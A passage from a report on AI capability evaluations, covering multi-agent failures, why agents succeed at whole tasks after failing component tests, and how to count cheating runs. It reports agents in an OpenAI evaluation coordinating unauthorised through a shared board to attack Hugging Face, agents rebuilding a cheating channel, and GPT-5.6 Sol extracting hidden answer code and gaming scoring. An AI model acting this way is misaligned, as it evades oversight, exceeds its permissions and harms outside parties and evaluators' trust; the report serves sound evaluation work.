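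People have similar trouble. Park and colleagues cite 1985 work by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, and later studies, which found that groups often fail to identify and use important facts that only some members know. In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus the losses from a faulty process. The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because newcomers need teaching and partly because each one adds lines of communication. A new copy of a model can read the project's records in seconds, so it needs much less teaching, but it still adds lines of communication. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, and that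 some of these failures may be more common among agents.

### Where the failures occur

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular scaffolds for teams of agents on more than 200 tasks, with six human experts marking what went wrong. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Problems with the specification, meaning the task and the roles the agents had to follow, made up 41.8% of the failures. Another 36.9% arose between agents, for example at handoffs, and 21.3% came from poor checking of the result. The final version of the paper covers more than 1,600 recorded runs and renames the first group "system design issues".

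Testing each agent alone on its own part would miss every failure in the second group, because those failures need at least two agents. It would also miss many in the first group, because people who write component tests normally give the agent a clear task and role. The percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often teams fail. An unclear instruction can also make a single agent fail, so the failures in the first group aren't all due to teamwork.

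Later work on discussions between agents also attributes much of the trouble to how the agents interact. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed runs on medical, financial, programming and other tasks. The agents more often failed to correct an error or settled on a bad decision than made isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's answers, and some teams ignored a member that had been right. The study covered only failed runs, so its figures exclude every case in which discussion corrected a wrong answer.

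Many of these faults are in the scaffold, which an operator can change without changing the model. An evaluator who tests a model with a poor scaffold may record a failure that a better scaffold would prevent a month later. Before Sumner changed a few lines of instructions, his runs would have looked like evidence that many copies of Claude could not share a project.

### Agents that organised themselves

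Humans designed all of these teams, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI formed a team that nobody had authorised. During a cybersecurity evaluation, each agent was in its own closed environment and was supposed to work separately, but the agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted several days.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored their work. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a general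 way of cheating within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

An evaluator who treated the runs as 1,200 separate attempts would overestimate what one agent can do alone, because an agent could use what hundreds of others had discovered. Testing each agent in real isolation, and assuming it would stay isolated in use, would lead the evaluator to underestimate what the agents could do together. The agents cooperated without a user or programmer having to plan it, so the lack of a scaffold for teamwork did not guarantee that they would work alone.

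We can't tell from the incident how much the cooperation added, because nobody ran the same agents without the message board. With 1,200 copies at work, a few might have succeeded just because there were so many attempts. The record of who did what is also imperfect. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

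It was probably not an isolated event, though. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, cites a timeline in which agents in training had used shared infrastructure to cheat together weeks earlier, after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, and within days the agents had recreated the channel. Both episodes come from one company and probably from closely related models, so they are weak evidence of how other agents would behave. They are still a reason for evaluators to check the network records before reporting a result as the work of a single agent, and to test many copies together if the developer plans to run them that way.

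## When the whole is easier than its parts

An agent sometimes completes a whole task without help from retries, users or scaffolds, even though it failed a component test on one of the steps. That couldn't happen if the last two of the five premises both held. The equal-difficulty premise is that every step is as hard alone as inside the project, and the same-route premise is that the agent has to take every step the evaluator listed. Both can fail for people too.

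### Sums on the street and on paper

Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, studied five young street vendors in Brazil. While selling, the children solved 98.2% of 63 problems correctly. The researchers then gave them paper and pencil and asked them to do sums they had already done at work. The children solved 73.7% of the sums presented as word problems and 36.8% of those presented as bare arithmetic.

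*Street math and diglossia* (2017), a blog post, quotes one case from the study. A customer asked for three coconuts at 40 cruzeiros each, and the girl selling them counted aloud, "40, 80, 120". On paper, she worked out 40 × 3 as 70, explaining, "Lower the zero; 4 and 3 is 7". At work she had added up prices, but when given the same sum on paper, she tried to follow a half-remembered school procedure that she couldn't use.

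Practice can't explain the drop, because the children had already solved these sums once, which should have made the paper test easier. Putting the sums in stories closed about three fifths of the gap between the children's scores when selling and their scores on bare arithmetic, although the stories involved no real coconuts or customers.

Five children is a very small sample, but a much larger study found a similar pattern. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed children in Kolkata and Delhi. They report that nearly all of the 1,436 who worked in markets did complex calculations well at work. According to the economist Esther Duflo, quoted by MIT News, these children did worse when a problem went from concrete to abstract, and schoolchildren without market jobs did worse when it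 went from abstract to concrete. The schoolchildren were more accurate on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved.

An evaluator who tested only bare arithmetic would therefore have underestimated the market children and overestimated the schoolchildren. Most of the part-task experiments couldn't have revealed the underestimate, because people in them learned the parts and were then tested on the whole. Goettl and Shute's backward-transfer test came closest, since it tested people on parts they had never practised separately. The human evidence misleads on this point only if someone treats the part-task training studies as all the evidence there is.

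### Why a failed part may not matter

At least four things can let an agent complete a project after failing a test on one of its steps.

| What differs in the whole task | Example in a network intrusion |
|---|---|
| The agent has information that the isolated test left out | It can't guess a password in an exercise, but during the intrusion it has already read a memo on how the company forms its passwords |
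| The environment gives feedback | The exercise marks its script wrong without running it, while a real server returns an error message that shows what to change |
| There is slack, so a weak result is enough | The exercise asks for one administrator's password, while the intrusion works with any employee's |
| Another route avoids the part | It can't break into the file server, but finds a copy of the files on an unprotected backup |

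A whole task can be much easier than one of its parts when any one of many targets will do. Suppose an agent can crack 2% of a company's passwords. On a test that asks for one particular password, it will fail 98 times in 100. But if any of 500 accounts would do, and the agent's chances on each are independent, it will almost certainly get into at least one.

These differences often occur together. The coconut seller had a familiar situation to reason about and also used another method. An evaluator still needs to tell them apart. If the component test is missing information, the evaluator can add it, but improving the test won't help if the agent doesn't need the step being tested.

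### Information from the rest of the project

In OpenAI's *GDPval* study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked models to do office tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compared the results with an expert's work without knowing which was which. To measure the effect of missing context, the researchers shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions, and in particular it struggled to work out the missing context.

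An evaluator who cuts a step out of a project can easily remove the same kind of information. The result also supports the opposite concern, since real employers often leave out such details, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people may need considerable effort to find out what a task involves. A component test underestimates an agent if it provides less information than the real project, and overestimates it if it provides more.

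Newer models also lose points when they lack context. *Learn from Move* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks in which it saw a scene from its own position and acted through a graphical interface. The researchers added two sentences to the instructions, one telling the model to explore the environment first and the other that the view was egocentric. On the same 50 episodes of each task, its success rate rose by 26 percentage points on one task and 20 on another. Without those sentences, an evaluator would have mistaken the model's failure to understand the setting for an inability to do the task.

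In both experiments, people supplied or removed the information by hand. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) tested agents that gathered it themselves while fixing reported problems in software. In the isolated tests, an agent did one phase of the work and received correct results for the others, so its own earlier mistakes couldn't affect its score. Agents nevertheless scored noticeably higher on the same phases when they did the whole job. The researchers attribute this to the context agents gain by working through connected phases. For example, an agent that has already run a program and seen it fail has more information about the fault than one that has only read a description.

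An agent can do worse when its instructions are divided, even if it eventually receives all of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. The models received each instruction either complete or in pieces, with at most one new piece per turn. In one problem, the model first received only the question of when Jay would be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages added how many snowballs Jay could make per hour, how many he needed and how fast they melted.

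The tasks required the same final answer whether models received the instructions all at once or in pieces over several messages, but average performance was 39% lower with the pieces. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93.0 to 46.0. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

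The models tended to answer too early, guess at details they hadn't yet been given, and then rely on those guesses. Repeating every piece of the instruction in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with the complete instruction from the start. Most of the loss was in reliability. The score a model reached in its best runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

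An evaluator who leads a model through a project one instruction at a time could therefore underestimate what it would do with the full instructions. The conversations in the experiment weren't component tests, though, because the model still had to combine the pieces. Laban and colleagues warn that testing a model on a series of separate questions, each answerable on its own, overestimates how well it handles a user who reveals requirements gradually. The users were simulated, and the models are now several generations old.

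### Feedback and slack

Feedback and slack both appear in *Imaging-101* (2026), a test of scientific programming that asked agents to reconstruct images from measurements. It tested whether a model could plan each project, whether the separate pieces of code it wrote passed their own tests, and whether a team of agents could complete the whole task. It compared these results for Claude Opus 4.6.

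The agents completed 8 of the 22 tasks on which the plan was sound but the separately tested code failed. They completed 3 of the 22 on which both the plan and the code failed, and 1 of the 6 on which only the plan was wrong. An evaluator who took any failed component as proof that the agents could not complete the whole task would therefore have been wrong on 12 of these 50 tasks.

The researchers credit most of these recoveries to feedback. If two pieces of code handle data in different shapes, the program stops with an error when the agent joins them. A faulty calculation may give results that grow without limit or produce an obviously poor image. The agent can use these signals to find the mistake, whereas the isolated test only records that the code is wrong. An evaluator could measure this effect by repeating the end-to-end test without the error messages and quality measures.

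An agent chose the wrong method but still succeeded because its image was within the permitted error. A component test that requires a particular plan would count that as a failure, although the project needs only a good enough image. With one success in six such tasks, we can't estimate how often this happens.

Ordinary work may often leave room for error. When experts preferred a professional's work to GPT-5's in GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how bad the model's version was. Just under half of the ratings called it "acceptable but subpar", about 29% called it bad or catastrophic, and 23% preferred it to the professional's. A component test that measures whether an agent matches an expert will underestimate the agent in a project that needs only usable work. The expert standard may be the right one for a project with little room for error, such as a laboratory procedure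 that fails if one concentration is slightly wrong.

### Right answers without the expected steps

Older language systems often answered a complex question correctly while failing the simpler questions it was made of. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) tested three such systems on 1,000 questions that seemed to require two facts. One question asked what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The researchers also asked separately which film it was and what year the band performed the promo for that film.

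One system gave the right year, 1999, for the full question but named the wrong film. Depending on the system, 49.8% to 60.4% of the full questions it answered correctly had at least one sub-question it got wrong.

Missing a sub-question still made a system less likely to answer the full question correctly, but systems often succeeded anyway. Based on the published counts, a system got the full question right 82% to 91% of the time when it answered both sub-questions correctly, and 38% to 49% of the time when it missed at least one.

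The systems didn't need to know the film, because they could look for a year near the words "Guns N' Roses". Tang and colleagues found that the words around the answer often resembled the second half of the question. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) cites a 2019 finding that only 27% of the questions in the same collection needed several steps of reasoning. Many of the whole tasks therefore didn't require a part that the evaluator had listed.

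Capture-the-flag challenges allow a comparison closer to a dangerous capability evaluation. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 40 of these challenges in two modes. In unguided mode, the agent was told only to find the flag. In guided mode, it first answered a series of questions that led towards the flag. The table shows how many flags each model found with one attempt per challenge.

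| Model | Flags found unguided | Flags found guided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |

Three models found more flags without guidance, but only one more each. In total, guidance raised the number of flags from 31 to 35 out of a possible 320. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts with each of four scaffolds. In those eight comparisons, guidance never lowered the score and usually raised it. So Cybench is poor evidence that these models did better without guidance, though it shows that dividing a challenge into steps helped surprisingly little.

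The step limits may partly explain why. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the entire challenge, while a guided one had five for each question, including the last. An agent that needed eight steps to extract the flag after finding the flaw could do so only in the unguided run.

Scores on the questions also predicted poorly which models would find the flag. In guided mode, o1-preview had the highest average score on the questions, 46.8%, but found four flags, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9% and found six.

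In one Cybench run, GPT-4o found the flag after the evaluators supplied a step it had failed, much as a knowledgeable user might. It couldn't say which file contained the flaw that let an attacker bypass a one-time password, but the next question named the file, and GPT-4o answered the later questions. The run therefore doesn't show that an agent can succeed without a necessary part of the task.

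The result of a guided test also depends on the quality of the guide. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gave recent models step-by-step instructions across twelve combinations of model and task. Good instructions improved performance in eight of the twelve. Bad instructions lowered it in all twelve, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. When instructions started well and then became misleading, models usually did worse than if the guidance had stopped. A poor list of steps was also worse than none for some of the phone apps in Tran's experiment.

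### Few matched comparisons

A good test of the equal-difficulty premise is to give the same agent the same step alone and inside the whole task, with the same tools, budget and scoring. Very few studies of 2026 models do this, and their results conflict. *SWE-Cycle* and *Imaging-101* found cases where agents did better than their isolated results suggested. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found the opposite.

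In that study, agents processed experimental data in stages, ending with a statistical comparison. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final comparison as a separate task, but no configuration completed it as part of the whole pipeline. They were also worse at aligning images, tracking points on an animal's body and classifying its behaviour in the pipeline than when they did each task separately. Each test had three trials, so the size of these losses is uncertain.

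The two kinds of result are compatible. Completing an earlier phase of a software repair can teach an agent about the program, which makes the next phase easier. The neuroscience agents' final comparison depended on the output of every earlier stage, so errors in that output made it harder. The researchers replaced the agents' results with correct ones at two points in the pipeline to find where the errors arose. An evaluator can use the same technique to separate the difficulty of a step from the quality of the agent's earlier output.

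In some systems, a step is about as hard in a sequence as it is alone. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), simulated robots learned three skills and then performed them in sequence. Their chances of completing the steps were 0.956, 0.912 and 0.985, each given success at the step before, and the product matches the observed success rate of about 0.858. These chances differed from the skills' success rates in isolation by less than 0.03. Each skill started only after the previous one had met a fixed condition, so it probably began from much the same position as in training, which isn't guaranteed for an agent on a company network.

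Other recent results show a gap between parts and wholes but don't match the two. On *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of office work in healthcare, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of whole tasks. As with the checkpoints in MacAgentBench, the subtasks came from the same runs as the whole tasks, so some gap was almost inevitable. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a set of robot tasks that combine reasoning and movement, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 34.6% of episodes, and the researchers conclude that current systems can perform single skills but rarely combine them. The review by Albayaydh and colleagues reports that skill at single calls to software tools doesn't predict success over several turns. In Everitt and colleagues' block tasks, models also measured less carefully when measuring was part of a larger job.

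A failed whole task doesn't prove that a particular part is hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information from earlier in a security task, but *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) showed that it had mostly failed to obtain the information. Similarly, Mythos Preview didn't reach the industrial equipment in AISI's "Cooling Tower", so its failure doesn't show how well it can handle that equipment. *Beyond End-to-End Success* recommends reporting both the overall success rate and the agent's performance in runs that reached the relevant step.

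Agents seem to fall short of their component scores more often than they exceed them, but the exceptions are frequent enough that a failed component test is, on its own, weak evidence that an agent can't complete the whole project. No matched study cited here tested a harmful project, so evaluators can't infer from the results for software or brain data whether component tests would overstate or understate an agent's ability to carry out an intrusion or a laboratory procedure. The direction of the error would depend on the mechanism at work.

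### Other reasons for a surprising success

An agent that fails a part and then completes the whole may have done so by chance. Suppose it has a 70% chance of completing a step, whether alone or inside the project. If the evaluator tests it once in each setting, it will fail alone and succeed in the project 21% of the time, even though the step is equally hard in both. Chance could explain some of the recoveries in *Imaging-101*, but an evaluator would need repeated runs to tell how many.

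The component test may also be wrong. Tang's team first required answers to match the expected text exactly, so "City of Angles" failed because the answer key had "City of Angles (film)". With a looser rule, the share of correctly answered questions that had a failed sub-question dropped to roughly 40–50%. The strict marking therefore explained only part of the effect.

Some of the remaining errors may come from unfamiliar wording. In the Schwarzenegger example, the second sub-question named the film and had the same answer as the full question, so it should have been easier. Yet two of the three systems did worse on second sub-questions than on the full ones. They may have learned to handle the long questions in that collection and had trouble with shorter ones, as the coconut seller did with a written sum.

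Memorised answers can make a whole task look easier than its parts because whole tasks are more likely to be public. The challenges in Cybench came from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, but Zhang and colleagues wrote the subtask questions. A model's training data could therefore have included published solutions to the challenges but not the answers to the new questions. The researchers thought this had little effect on most of their results but couldn't rule out an effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024. That model was one of the three that found more flags without guidance than with it.

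Remembering a solution is sometimes a real ability. A model that remembers how to exploit a flaw in widely used server software can use this against any company that runs the software without the fix, but one that remembers only the hidden text from one competition has learned nothing an attacker could use. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by changing the names, addresses and hidden text and then running the challenge again.

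Shortcuts like the one in the Guns N' Roses question need a similar check. An evaluator could add a paragraph about another promo by the same band in a different year. A system that identifies the film will still choose 1999, while one that looks for a year near the band's name may not. Tang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yichen Jiang and Mohit Bansal that added such misleading paragraphs and found that systems relied on shortcuts. A shortcut matters less if the real project's documents rarely contain misleading paragraphs, because it will usually work on them too.

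### When cheating counts as capability

Agents can also complete a test by breaking its rules, and how evaluators treat those runs can determine the result. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it.

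| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and two are far above its 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, but it based this on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

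No rule for counting these runs works in every case. Suppose an agent solves a task fairly in three of ten runs, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the agent cheats only when it can't solve the task, 30% is the right estimate of what it can do fairly. But if it cheats whenever it can, it might have been able to solve the task fairly in some of those four runs, which would make 30% too low. Discarding runs also removes more evidence from some tasks than from others. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

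Assessing danger also requires checking whether the forbidden route would exist outside the test, because METR's definition covers both tricks that work only on a test and methods that would work on a real target but were ruled out by the instructions.

| What the agent did in the test | Would it work in a real project? | How an evaluator should count it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the test's hidden files | No, because a real target has no answer key | As a failure |
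| Attacked a machine that the instructions had put off limits | Yes, because a criminal can ignore the instructions | As a success |
| Used a flaw that the evaluators had left in a simulated network by accident | Only if real networks have the same flaw | As a success if they do |
| Faked a record saying that a job was finished | Only if the project needs someone to believe the record | As a success for a fraud, but not for a project that needs the job done |

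In both examples METR describes, the model got information about the scoring, which a real software project wouldn't contain. The examples give little reason to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could do honest work lasting 270 hours. But finding and extracting deliberately hidden files is useful to an intruder. An evaluator can record both that the model failed to write the program and that it showed some skill at breaking into the test.

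In July, OpenAI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, apparently to get scoring information that was useless outside their evaluation. If the evaluators had only marked those runs as failures, the record would have left out the break-in, which was the most dangerous thing the agents did.

Cheating can also inflate an agent's score on a component test. In *SWE-Cycle*, agents often gamed the tests with code that passed when the evaluators ran it but failed when they inspected it. An evaluator can learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again. If the agent then succeeds fairly, it had the ability but took a shortcut the first time. If it keeps failing, the earlier pass showed only that it could game the test. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluator should also state the rules plainly in the second run.
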